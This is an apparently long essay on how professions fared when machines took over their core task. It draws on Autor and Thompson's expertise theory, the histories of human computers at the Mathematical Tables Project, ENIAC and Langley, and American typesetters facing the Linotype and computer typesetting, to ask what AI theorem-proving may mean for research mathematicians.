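# What happened to expert professions whose main task was automated, and what it suggests for research mathematicians

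## How a profession can lose its main task and survive

In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that research mathematicians had failed to prove, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians earn their standing with one another by proving theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. It became unclear what would be left of the profession and who would pay for it.

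Machines took over the main work of people who did long calculations by hand, and later of typesetters and many translators. They also beat the best human players at chess and Go. Some of these occupations vanished and others still exist. To explain the difference, economists look at the tasks that make up each job.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's ability to perform tasks. Most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine rarely takes over all of them at once. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to patients, manages staff and writes up findings.

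The modern version of this view goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, mental or manual, and make people more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. By that account, computers would help mathematicians rather than replace them. AI systems learn from examples and don't need written rules, so the boundary between the two kinds of task has moved, but people still ask which tasks a machine takes over.

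*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains how new tasks can offset the effects of automation on workers. A company that makes shirts has to decide whether people or machines will do the design, knitting, accounting and selling. Each task given to a machine cuts labor's share of the value produced, and can cut the demand for workers even as output per worker rises. This is called the displacement effect. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise labor's share and the demand for workers, which is called the reinstatement effect. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such new work often calls for new expertise, and that it pays a premium.

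The premium usually goes to people other than those whose work was automated. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. A profession's history therefore looks different depending on whom one follows, and a few terms help to distinguish these groups.

The *core task* is the task that defines a profession, takes the longest training and earns its members their standing. For a research mathematician it is proving new theorems. An *adjacent role* is paid work close to the core task that draws on some of the same knowledge, such as checking, explaining, teaching or running the machine. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition and refereeing, which are adjacent roles. *Consolation work* is an adjacent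 role that someone takes because their core task has gone, usually with less pay, standing or interest. Teaching a lecture course can therefore be consolation work for some people, but not for those whose vocation is teaching.

*Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of its core task, to a machine or a new group of workers that can do the work better or more cheaply. An *incumbent* is already in the occupation when that happens. An *entrant* would have joined later and can still choose another occupation.

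### Which task the machine takes

The most useful theory here comes from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which starts with two American office jobs. In the 1970s, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock and computed prices. Computers took over much of both jobs. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

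They explain this by the tasks the software left for people to do. Accounting clerks kept the difficult cases that need judgment, while inventory clerks kept the counting and shelf-stacking.

Two assumptions turn this idea into a theory. The first is that levels of expertise are ranked, so a worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. The second is that a job's tasks cannot be divided among workers, so whoever holds the job must do every task that machines do not. For example, professionals who travel for work file their own expense claims because nobody else knows what each expense was for. So only workers who can do the hardest remaining task can hold the job.

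In the formal model, expertise runs from 0 to 1. Let *e* be a worker's level, φ the level of the hardest task in an occupation, and *I* the level that machines have reached. The worker can hold the job if φ ≤ max(*e*, *I*), because either the worker can do the hardest task or a machine now does it. As *I* rises toward φ, machines take the easier tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, and pay rises. When *I* reaches φ, machines take over the last expert task. Anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers arrive, employment jumps, and pay drops at once to the unskilled wage. Employment then slowly declines. Because pay rises until the drop, a profession's prosperity during automation does not prove that it is safe.

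In these equations, machines take over the easiest tasks first and then move on to harder ones. A machine that takes the hardest task and leaves those of middling difficulty is a different case, though the paper notes that the structure allows tasks to go in any order, and its data include every order.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise a task requires by the vocabulary used to describe it. Specialists coin short words for things that they discuss constantly and other people seldom mention, so a task that can't be described without such words probably needs a specialist. "Elasticity" and "pernicious" are both rare, but "elasticity" is stronger evidence of expertise because it turns up mostly in economics, while "pernicious" can turn up anywhere. The measure starts from an index of word frequency, 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4), where *U* is a word's frequency per million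 words, adjusted for how widely it spreads across subjects. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reverse the scale so that rare words score high, correct it with a list of words that fourth-graders know, and average over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation.

This measure is crude, as they admit. It gives a low score to "devises procedures for physical testing of materials", which is physicists' work described in everyday words. Executives, whose official duties include things like improving efficiency, also score low. The measure does worst on abstract work described in plain language, which is a reason not to rely on it for mathematics in particular. It does better across the whole economy. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16 log points more in 1980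 and 31 more in 2018 (a log point is roughly one percent). Among occupations with similar levels of education, the differences were about 14 and 17 log points. An earlier lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024), illustrates the link between expertise and pay with two jobs that both keep traffic from colliding. The median crossing guard earned $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380.

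They then compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained. They used a language model to match tasks whose wording had changed. Proofreaders lost easy tasks, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, and the average expertise of their work rose. It fell for dispatchers, who lost hard tasks such as rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

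Over the four decades, a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18 percent higher pay, or about 15 percent counting only changes in expertise that came from lost tasks. But a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in expertise went with about 5 percent fewer workers per decade, relative to other occupations. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers. Autor and Thompson conclude that the number of tasks acts like demand for workers, while the expertise those tasks require acts like a limit on supply.

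These are correlations, and some third factor might have changed both an occupation's tasks and its pay. The paper's second test therefore uses the economy-wide decline in routine tasks, which fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018 because computers took them over. It estimates how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared, and compares that prediction with what happened to pay. Pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose by a similar amount in those predicted to gain it.

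The employment result in this second test is weaker. With all occupations included, there is no detectable effect. An effect appears only after the paper drops four occupations that shrank drastically: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operators, textile machine operators and a group of office machine operators. The paper calls these outliers and says that such cases run counter to a model in which every job contains some work that no machine can do. Typists and bank tellers never enter the test, because every task on their 1977 lists was routine, which would leave no tasks to score. All these occupations are relevant to the question of what happens when a profession loses its main task, but the theory only describes jobs in which some work remains.

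It also describes occupations, not individual workers. Most accounting clerks in 2018 had not been clerks in 1980, and the authors could not separate a fall in existing workers' pay from the arrival of lower-paid newcomers. Measuring what individual workers lost would require other data.

Newer evidence supports Autor and Thompson's theory on pay but not on jobs. Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose slightly in jobs where the tasks exposed to AI were the less skilled ones. But according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), automation that lowered the expertise in a job went with stagnant wages and job losses. Autor and Thompson would expect more jobs in that case. Newcomers may need more than two and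 a half years to enter these jobs. Or employers may not have wanted much more of what these workers produce, a possibility important enough to work through with numbers.

### An invented example

Suppose a country has 1,000 appraisers of old violins. Each valuation takes ten hours. The appraiser spends six identifying the maker, a skill that takes a decade to learn; three writing a report on the instrument's condition, which takes a year to learn; and one explaining the result to the owner, which anybody can do. Only these 1,000 people can identify makers. They charge $60 an hour, so a valuation costs $600. Each works 2,000 hours a year, so together they produce 200,000 valuations a year.

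Then a scanner becomes able to identify the maker at almost no cost. A valuation now takes four hours of work by someone with a year's training. About 20,000 people have that or similar training and earn $25 an hour in other jobs, so competition lowers the hourly rate to $25 and the price of a valuation to $100. The number of jobs depends on how many more owners want a valuation at that price.

| | Valuations a year | Jobs | Hourly pay | Total pay |
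|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner | 200,000 | 1,000 | $60 | $120 million |
| After, same demand | 200,000 | 400 | $25 | $20 million |
| After, demand doubles | 400,000 | 800 | $25 | $40 million |
| After, demand grows fivefold | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | $25 | $100 million |

Employment recovers only once demand reaches two and a half times its old level. In the last row, a statistician would see a trade that had doubled in size, even though the original appraisers' pay had fallen by more than half and their 1,000 new colleagues could never have done the old job.

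If the machine instead writes the condition reports and people still do the identification, a valuation takes seven hours and costs $420 at the old rate. Only the same 1,000 experts can do the work, and they can now produce about 286,000 valuations a year, 43 percent more than before. If the lower price increases demand by more than 43 percent, they can raise their rates. If demand grows by less, some of them run short of work, and either pay or the number of jobs has to fall.

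Losing the easy task is good for experts only if demand rises enough when the price of their work falls. Autor and Thompson assume that it does. In their model, a lower price for an occupation's output always raises total spending on it. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because the economy needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because expertise was scarce.

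The example also assumes that identification and reporting stay in one job, which they might not. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes weak bundles of tasks, where AI can take over one task and leave a narrower job, from strong bundles, where doing one task helps enough with the others to keep them together. An appraiser who learns something about the maker while inspecting the varnish has a strong bundle.

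### What to ask about each profession

Four things, then, are worth finding out about any profession that has lost its core task.

One factor is how quickly the task is automated. If it takes thirty years, existing practitioners can retire and newcomers can train for something else, but if it takes three, people are left in mid-career with expertise that nobody will pay for.

Another question is which roles remained and how much of the old expertise they needed. The role usually suggested is checking the machine's work, but it may require less expertise and provide less work than the original task did. In the theory of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a worker whose tasks AI has absorbed needs only the skill to verify the end result, and many tasks take less time to verify than to do.

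Those roles may have gone to incumbents, as consolation for the work they had lost, or to newcomers who had never learned the core task and would accept lower pay.

The last question is how long the roles lasted, since the remaining tasks may be automated later. Scanners and inventory software left Amazon's warehouse workers with the physical part of the job, and Autor and Thompson note that the company is now trying to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots.

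## Human computers, from the 1930s to the 1960s

Until about 1945, a computer was a person whose job was to do long calculations by hand. From the late nineteenth century, astronomers, statisticians and armies employed computers, who used slide rules, printed tables and desk calculating machines. Electronic machines later took over the work and the name.

Surviving records from three large American groups of human computers, in New York, Philadelphia and Virginia, only partly support the common view that the profession fared well after automation. Dutykh (2026) takes this view in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before*, conceding that the digital computer destroyed these jobs but adding that "the same people took the higher jobs which it created".

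### How people did the calculations

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York was the largest of the three. The Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, started it in 1938. By 1940 the project had 450 staff, which made it the largest computing organization in the world, according to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Prehistory* records that it produced 37 volumes of tables of logarithms, trigonometric functions and other values that scientists at the time looked up in books.

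A planning committee chose the functions and broke each calculation into simple steps. The computers carried out the steps, and a separate group checked for errors. Desk calculators were common by the late 1930s, but most of the computers used pencil and paper because the agency running the project wanted to employ as many people as possible, according to a historical note by the NSA. Their tables contained very few errors.

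Gertrude Blanch headed the committee. She had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell but had not found a job as a mathematician, and she heard about the project through a night class. Grier writes in *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that no successful mathematician would risk their reputation on a relief project.

The Philadelphia group worked for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Gunners needed firing tables to aim, and during the Second World War the laboratory moved part of the work of calculating them to the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. Nearly 200 women worked as ballistics computers, according to *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999).

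Kathleen McNulty, one of the first of these computers, later described the method. A shell might leave the gun at 2,800 feet per second, and gravity and the air changed its speed and direction throughout its flight. The computer calculated the shell's position after a tenth of a second, used the result to calculate the next position, and continued until the shell hit the ground. Each step took about fifteen multiplications and a square root. Near the speed of sound, where the shell wobbled, the steps might have to be ten times shorter.

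An early mistake would spoil everything after it, so McNulty checked her work every four lines with Simpson's rule, a formula for the area under a curve. She also repeatedly took the differences between neighboring numbers, a standard way to find mistakes. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, the differences become 3, 5, 8 and 8, and the break in the pattern shows roughly where the error is. A firing table took about a month, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*.

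The work took less mathematics than this might suggest. McNulty had a mathematics degree but had never heard of numerical integration, as this step-by-step method is called. The textbook didn't help her much, and she learned when someone showed her how to do it on a calculator. *The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996) gathers the recollections of ten of these women. When the Army ran out of mathematics graduates, it hired graduates of other subjects who had some mathematics, then high-school graduates, and gave them a course. Marlyn Wescoff had trained to teach social studies and English, and got her job because she could operate an adding machine.

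The third group worked in Virginia at Langley, the main laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports five women in the first computing pool in 1935, 75 in 1942 and about 400 trained by 1946. They read air pressures from photographs of wind-tunnel instruments, ran the calculations and plotted the results for the engineers, who had previously done this work themselves, more slowly.

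Most Langley computers had a degree, but the civil service classed them as "subprofessional". In the 1940s their pay ranged from $1,440 a year for a junior computer to $3,200 for a chief. Men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600. Computing still paid better than most jobs open to women. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she came to Langley in 1942.

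Calculation was therefore the core task of these workers, but it gave them little status. When Betty Jean Jennings, a student in Missouri, applied for a job at the Moore School, the head of her department advised her to teach instead, because she would be one of many people doing repetitive work. She went anyway and did find the work repetitive.

### What the machines took over, and when

The Army paid the Moore School to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to produce firing tables faster. The machine ran its first large problem, for the weapons designers at Los Alamos, in late 1945. At its public demonstration in February 1946, it calculated a shell's path in less time than the shell would take to fly it.

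Newspapers reported that ENIAC could do several weeks' work in fifteen seconds. Light points out that this figure omits the time women spent setting up the problem. At first they had to rearrange cables and switches for every new task, and Fritz likens this to designing a new machine each time. Engineers and programmers made the process easier in 1947 and 1948 by converting ENIAC to run from stored instructions.

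Most of the Philadelphia computers had left by then because the war was over and the Army had moved the group's work back to Aberdeen in November 1945, not because of ENIAC. Lila Todd, a supervisor, recalled that she was among the few who chose to move with it. ENIAC did not move there until early 1947, and in the meantime the laboratory was still hiring people to calculate by hand. Homé McAllister started on firing tables in July 1946, five months after the demonstration.

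According to a 1948 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Light quotes, the government dropped most of its wartime research projects after Japan surrendered, and employers planned to replace women with men as the women left. At the National Bureau of Standards, men back from the war had taken most of the open computing jobs by 1946. Most of the people who worked as computers in 1944 were gone by 1950, but much of that loss came from the end of the war and employers' preference for men rather than automation.

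Langley switched to electronic computers later and more slowly. The laboratory acquired one built by Bell in 1947, and a group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed it while others continued to calculate by hand. Before his orbital flight in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn asked Katherine Johnson, who had joined Langley as a computer in 1953, to verify the machine's figures. Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer as late as 1967, and McLennan and Gainer follow the occupation there into the 1970s. The change at Langley took about 25 years, which gave women already in the job time to learn to use the machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans* describes a faster decline, with human computers quickly disappearing in the middle of the century.

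For a while the machines also created work for people who could calculate. Before ENIAC was running, Wescoff and her colleague Ruth Lichterman worked out a trajectory by hand, following the same steps the machine would, so that the programmers could compare the machine's results with the hand calculation. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of computers at Langley, spent part of her later career repeating the machines' calculations, according to EBSCO's *Dorothy Johnson Vaughan*. This checking was an adjacent role that used the old skill in full, but employers needed it only while they distrusted the machines, which became more reliable.

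### The ENIAC programmers

In 1945 the Army chose six of the Moore School computers to program ENIAC. They were McNulty, Wescoff, Lichterman, Jennings, Frances Bilas and Betty Snyder.

Accounts differ on how it chose them. Herman Goldstine, the Army officer responsible for the project, said that he picked six of the best. Todd remembered a meeting where each of the eight supervisors had to name one person they could spare from urgent work. The supervisors could not apply, because the Army did not want to interrupt the production of tables. Jennings remembered an open meeting, an interview and a list of five names and two reserves. She was the second reserve, and got in because one woman did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first reserve was on vacation. If Todd and Jennings are right, the new jobs did not necessarily go to the most skilled computers, some of whom were too useful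 in their old jobs to be considered.

The new work was harder. ENIAC had no manual yet, so the six studied its wiring diagrams and questioned the engineers who had designed each part. They learned it well enough to trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Light concludes that it would be hard to argue mechanization made their work less skilled. Programming was a step up for these women, and Jennings was ecstatic to get the work.

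But those six were about 3 percent of the nearly 200 wartime computers. More women joined the ENIAC group later, including Todd and McAllister, and in an earlier article Fritz named 23 women who had some connection with the machine. Not all 23 had been wartime computers, but even if they had, they would make up only about one in nine. This estimate leaves out any other wartime computers who may have learned to program elsewhere.

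ENIAC's first programmers had been human computers, as Dutykh says, but this does not show that most human computers became programmers. In Philadelphia, most of them clearly did not.

Most of the six did not stay long either. Wescoff resigned in December 1946 because she was about to marry. Bilas left in 1948, before the birth of her first son, and never returned to full-time work in computing. McNulty stayed only a short time after the move to Aberdeen, and Lichterman about two years. Jennings led a team of programmers at the Moore School and then worked on two of the first commercial computers. She stopped in 1951 to raise a family and returned to full-time work in 1967, as an editor. Only Snyder, whose degree was in journalism, had a long unbroken career. She worked on the UNIVAC computer, wrote an early program for sorting data, helped to standardize the FORTRAN programming language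 and retired in 1983.

Of the women Fritz describes, he finds that only two, Snyder and Todd, went on to extensive careers in computing, and Todd was away from 1947 to 1951 after taking maternity leave. Three more returned after years at home. Most of the rest married and gave up jobs they had enjoyed. Employers expected women to leave in this way. The Moore School's director of research hesitated to approve Jennings's programming contract until she assured him she planned to work for several years, and she realized he was worried about pregnancy.

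This makes it hard to measure what these women lost because of the machine. Many would have left paid work around 1947 even if nobody had built ENIAC, and some who left held the better jobs that ENIAC had created. The computers who never became programmers are also less well documented. Fritz briefly describes one woman he calls typical of them, Ruth Rauschenberger, who calculated bombing tables at Aberdeen until 1950 and then left to raise a family.

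Histories of the New York project are similarly selective. The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* credits the project's success largely to Blanch and her colleague Ida Rhodes, who both planned calculations. People still had to decide how to break a problem into steps for the new machines, and Blanch went on to do numerical analysis for the government after the war. Her career is weak evidence of what happened to the 450 people who carried out the steps.

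### Dorothy Vaughan's group

The best-known story of human computers becoming programmers comes from Langley. During the war the laboratory began to hire Black women with degrees and put them in a segregated unit, the West Area Computers. Dorothy Vaughan, a mathematics teacher, joined the unit in 1943 and became its head in 1949, which made her the NACA's first Black supervisor.

In the film *Hidden Figures* (2016), Vaughan sees that an IBM machine will put her group out of work. She learns FORTRAN, teaches it to the others and refuses a job with the machine unless they get jobs too. Twenty women then walk together from their basement office to the new computing laboratory, according to the Planetary Society's *Hidden Figures*.

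Thompson (1958), in *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson Regarding the Dissolution of Computers Unit*, closed the unit on May 5, 1958, and listed where its staff would go. Of the ten women left, Vaughan went to the Analytical Computing Branch and the other nine went to research branches, mostly ones working on wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

*Dorothy Vaughan* (2016), a NASA biography by Margot Lee Shetterly, who wrote the book behind the film, is closer to the popular version. It describes Vaughan as an expert FORTRAN programmer and states that she and "many of the former West Computers" joined a new computing division. The biography and the memo could both be accurate, because the memo covers only one day. Some of the nine may have moved to the division later, as may women who had left the unit before 1958. Computers in the research branches might also have learned to program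 there, since McLennan and Gainer report that human computers at Langley took on programming as the machines arrived. But the memo does rule out the whole group moving to the computing division in 1958.

According to EBSCO's entry, Vaughan taught FORTRAN to herself and to others, though the entry doesn't give a number. Dutykh repeats the story that she taught it to her group before the electronic computer arrived. But Langley had owned one since 1947, ten years before IBM released FORTRAN, so she can't have used the language to prepare them for Langley's first computer.

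The memo also shows that all ten women kept a job at the laboratory, and nine of them went to work alongside the people who used their calculations. The unit closed because the new agency, NASA, was abolishing its segregated offices, not simply because a machine had made it redundant. Langley had also long allowed its computers to keep working after they married and had children, which was unusual, and McLennan and Gainer write that many stayed for good in what they had expected to be a temporary job. Langley's employment policies probably explain the difference from Philadelphia better than the machines do.

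No one knows how many Langley computers became programmers rather than engineers or research assistants. The main early study, a manuscript by Beverly Golemba kept in the *Beverly E. Golemba papers*, is based on interviews with thirteen women, including Vaughan and Mary Jackson, who became an engineer. Langley had already trained about 400 computers by 1946. The Human Computer Project is still trying to recover the names of all the women who did this work at the NACA and NASA. Historians found women who stayed for decades more easily than those who left after two years, and women with remarkable careers were the most likely to get a biography.

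### The rank and pay of programming

The women who did become programmers entered an occupation that employers considered clerical. On the ENIAC project, men designed the hardware, and the women who programmed it had the title "operator". Light explains that managers gave programming to women because computing was already women's work and women already ran office machines. Programming paid slightly more than other clerical jobs. Goldstine recalled that the few men who tried it mostly wanted doctorates in mathematics or physics and found it a bit distasteful.

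The programmers got little public credit either. The War Department's 1946 press releases about ENIAC named the men who had led the project but none of the women. When the Army used a well-known photograph of the machine in a recruitment advertisement, it cropped the women out.

This does not fit well with Autor and Thompson's theory that pay rises when a machine takes over the easy tasks and leaves the expert ones. The programmers' work required more expertise than hand calculation, but their employers had decided what it was worth before anyone knew how difficult it would be.

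The ranking later changed. When the Ballistic Research Laboratory considered upgrading the ENIAC posts, it urged women with little formal mathematics to take courses. Marie Malone, a programmer with a degree in French and Spanish, earned graduate credits "in order to qualify for the job I already held". Light writes that by the time factories had automated the making of hardware, programming had become a man's job with higher status than in the 1940s. She gives no figures for pay or the share of women, so it is unclear from her account how large the change was or how much women already in the work lost by it.

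Women left programming gradually. From 1946 to about 1951, most of the programmers on the computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton were women. In 1956, the US Department of Labor was still encouraging women with mathematics degrees to consider programming, though it pressed them harder to become teachers.

At Langley, promotion remained difficult even for those who had made the move. Vaughan lost her supervisory position when her unit closed in 1958. She applied for other management posts but had not received one by the time she retired in 1971. Darden had studied programming in college before she arrived in 1967. After five years of computing and programming without a promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

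## Typesetters: one machine they kept and one they did not

The women who calculated by hand had little say over who would run the machines that replaced them. American typesetters, also called compositors, had one of the country's oldest unions. They got the jobs running the Linotype, but about ninety years later they lost their craft to the computer.

### The craft

Until the 1880s, compositors put metal letters in order by hand, backwards (Library of Congress, 2022). After printing, they returned each letter to its compartment, a chore called distribution. They measured their speed in ems per hour (an em is roughly the space of a capital M). In the mid-nineteenth century, 1,200 was quick and 2,000 was thought impossible, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *December 13*, but at least seven men later beat 2,000 in public contests. The Public Domain Review's *Twilight of the Velocipede*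 describes the banquet that typesetters gave Alex Duguid when he took the record in 1886. The New York Tribune tried out the Linotype in July of that year.

Compositors learned the trade in an apprenticeship of four to six years. Around 1980, the anthropologist Eve Hochwald interviewed 35 New York newspaper printers, most of whom had been apprentices between the 1920s and the 1960s. They started with menial jobs such as sweeping the floor, went on to making up pages and running the Linotype, and spent a day a week at the union's school (Hochwald 1988, *Cold Type*). They disagreed about whether the trade took that long to learn. Hochwald suspects that the long apprenticeship did at least as much to limit the number of printers as to teach them.

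### The Linotype

Some typesetting machines before the Linotype set type three times as fast as a good compositor, but someone had to sort the letters back into their compartments after printing. The machines were profitable only if boys or women did this for low wages, which the London compositors' union would not allow, according to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*. The Linotype made this sorting unnecessary. Its operator typed on a keyboard, the machine cast each line of type from molten metal, and printers melted the metal down for reuse afterwards.

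The best account of what followed is *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), by the economist George Barnett. He first estimated how many compositors the machines could have replaced. The United States and Canada had about 7,500 Linotypes at the start of 1904, and one operator set as much type as four people working by hand, which gives 30,000. Many offices ran their machines in shifts, with about one and a half operators per machine, which raises the figure to 45,000. But operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten, so Barnett subtracted a fifth, which gives 36,000.

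The number who lost their jobs was much smaller, though the first few years were bad. In 15 New York printing offices that had installed 293 machines by 1895, the number of regular printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine, not counting 396 substitutes who had also worked there. Newspapers in Melbourne bought Linotypes during a depression, and The Age immediately cut its staff from 120 to 44, according to the city's Old Treasury Building museum.

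In America, demand for typesetting then rose. Newspapers had been filling space with ready-made printing plates because hand composition cost so much, and they now set their own text. Publishers also competed by adding pages. Printers and publishers generally believed that by 1900 the newspapers that had bought machines around 1895 employed as many printers as before. This depended on newspapers setting more text. Barnett points out that if publishers had instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same newspaper, press operators would have gained but compositors would not, because a page needs setting only once however many copies are sold.

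The International Typographical Union decided early not to fight the machine. In 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use, it advised its local branches to accept them and to try to have union members run them at the same pay as hand compositors. The next year it ruled that only trained printers could operate them. It then kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, because they learned faster than the displaced men and would have taken their places. Local branches agreed to lower pay for members still learning, and some bought or rented machines for them to practice on. When hand compositors wanted to compete by cutting their rates, the union's president told them they would have to accept 40 to 60 percent less and could live better on almost any unskilled job.

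By 1904 operators in the ten largest cities earned about 20 percent more per hour than hand compositors had in 1891. Since they worked fewer hours, the minimum daily pay was about the same, but many operators got more than the minimum. They also had steadier work, but they agreed that the machine was far more exhausting.

Older compositors did worst. Many could not work the Linotype fast enough, and they had spent so long setting plain text that they could not move to other jobs in the printing office. Some went to small towns that had no Linotypes yet, and others left printing. Local unions in several cities limited members to five days' work a week so that the unemployed could work the remaining days, but Barnett thought this only postponed the older men's departure. He gives no figures for what they earned afterwards.

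### Why stonecutters and bottle blowers did worse

Barnett compared the Linotype with machines in two other trades with strong local or national unions, stonecutting and bottle making. The stone planer smoothed and shaped building stone, work that men had done with hammer and chisel. Semi-automatic bottle machines still needed a skilled operator, but the Owens machine, which came into use around 1905, made bottles automatically.

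| Machine | Hand workers whose output one worker could match | Demand during its introduction | Who ran it | Result for the hand workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Grew, largely because setting type became cheaper | Printers, at full union pay | Few left the trade, mostly older men |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Union members, at first for less than blowers earned | Few left the trade |
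| Stone planer | 8 | Did not grow, as builders turned to concrete and terra cotta | Few stonecutters | About half had left by 1915 |
| Owens bottle machine | 18 | Grew fast, mostly for other reasons | Unskilled attendants | With later automatic machines, cut skilled jobs from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924 |

Barnett found that five things determined how much skill went to waste: how fast the machine arrived, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much demand grew, how many workers each machine replaced, and how useful the old skill was in running the machine. Americans bought far more bottles, but that alone could not save the bottle blowers' jobs. An Owens machine worked at the same speed whoever watched it, so employers had no reason to pay for a blower.

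Barnett concluded that unions could do much more for the wages of members who kept their jobs than for the number of jobs. In June 1899, the stonecutters' union in Chicago forced every stone-planing machine in the city to stop, and the machines stood idle for about a year. In the long run, this kind of resistance helped send the work to non-union plants, but the stonecutters who kept their jobs lost little pay because other building unions backed them. The bottle blowers accepted lower rates to compete with the machine. In 1924 they earned about $7 a day, the same as in 1907, while most American wages had more than doubled.

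He thought that the printers had succeeded mainly because operating the Linotype required their skills. An operator still had to know nearly everything a hand compositor knew, except where the letters lay in the case, and had to apply that knowledge faster. Some employers tried unskilled operators and gave up. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also hired printers.

Hochwald gives more weight to power. She argues that the machine was not inherently that hard to learn, and that printers had to learn it as apprentices because the union had won near-monopoly control over training and hiring at the Tribune. This control also helped men keep women out. Women were about 15 percent of American printers in 1900 but only 5 percent of machine operators in 1904. In Scotland, women worked on a rival machine, the Monotype, until the men went on strike and in 1910 got employers to stop training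 women.

The Scottish case shows that people outside the male apprenticeship could set type by machine. But Barnett's evidence from non-union offices is hard to explain by union power alone, though he concedes that those offices could hire operators trained at the big union newspapers. Most likely, printers were better at the job, and the union made sure employers learned this before training anyone else.

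### The second machine

After the Second World War, publishers began to run Linotypes from punched paper tape, which someone could prepare elsewhere. They later adopted "cold type", in which a computer set the text and produced it on paper instead of in metal. *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) traces the decline of printers' skill from 1931 to 1978 and links the new equipment to falling profits in the industry.

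In New York the printers' union held off automated typesetting for more than a decade. *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) describes a stoppage that closed the city's main newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. The printers won strict limits on the use of typesetting tape, a ban on layoffs caused by it and a share of the savings. When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of what the paper would save in wages, and the owner gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

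The union had this power only as long as the newspapers could not print without it. In May 1974 the Daily News found that it could produce two million papers a day without its printers, according to History of Information. The union's leader, Bertram Powers, still got an eleven-year contract from the News and the Times that guaranteed printers jobs for life. It covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's page on the two papers' typesetting automation. Members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports.

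In return, the publishers could automate as much as they liked, ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained people, and leave jobs empty when printers left. The printers also gave up the right to strike. The publishers offered $2,500 to anyone who retired and gave each worker six months' paid leave. The cost of the guarantee would fall every year as men retired, which may be why the publishers agreed to it even after they had learned to print without the printers. The Times printed its last Linotype issue on July 2, 1978.

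### Guaranteed jobs without the old task

The agreement protected the printers' jobs and salaries, as tenure does for academics, but it could not keep the work worth doing. The Times retrained its Linotype operators in an eight-week course taught by people the printers scornfully called "typists". Proofreading and paste-up remained. In paste-up, printers cut out the computer's columns of text and pasted them onto a page. There was too little of this remaining work for the number of men.

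The sociologists Theresa Rogers and Nathalie Friedman studied these printers first. Their *Printers Face Automation* (1980) examined how the new technology affected the printers' work and retirement, and how those who retired early differed from those who stayed. Hochwald, who visited the composing rooms later, adds that money was a strong reason to stay, since printers earned about twice what their pensions would have paid, but it was not the only one. The 35 men she met were 62 on average. Eighteen of them could already have retired, and one was still working at 84.

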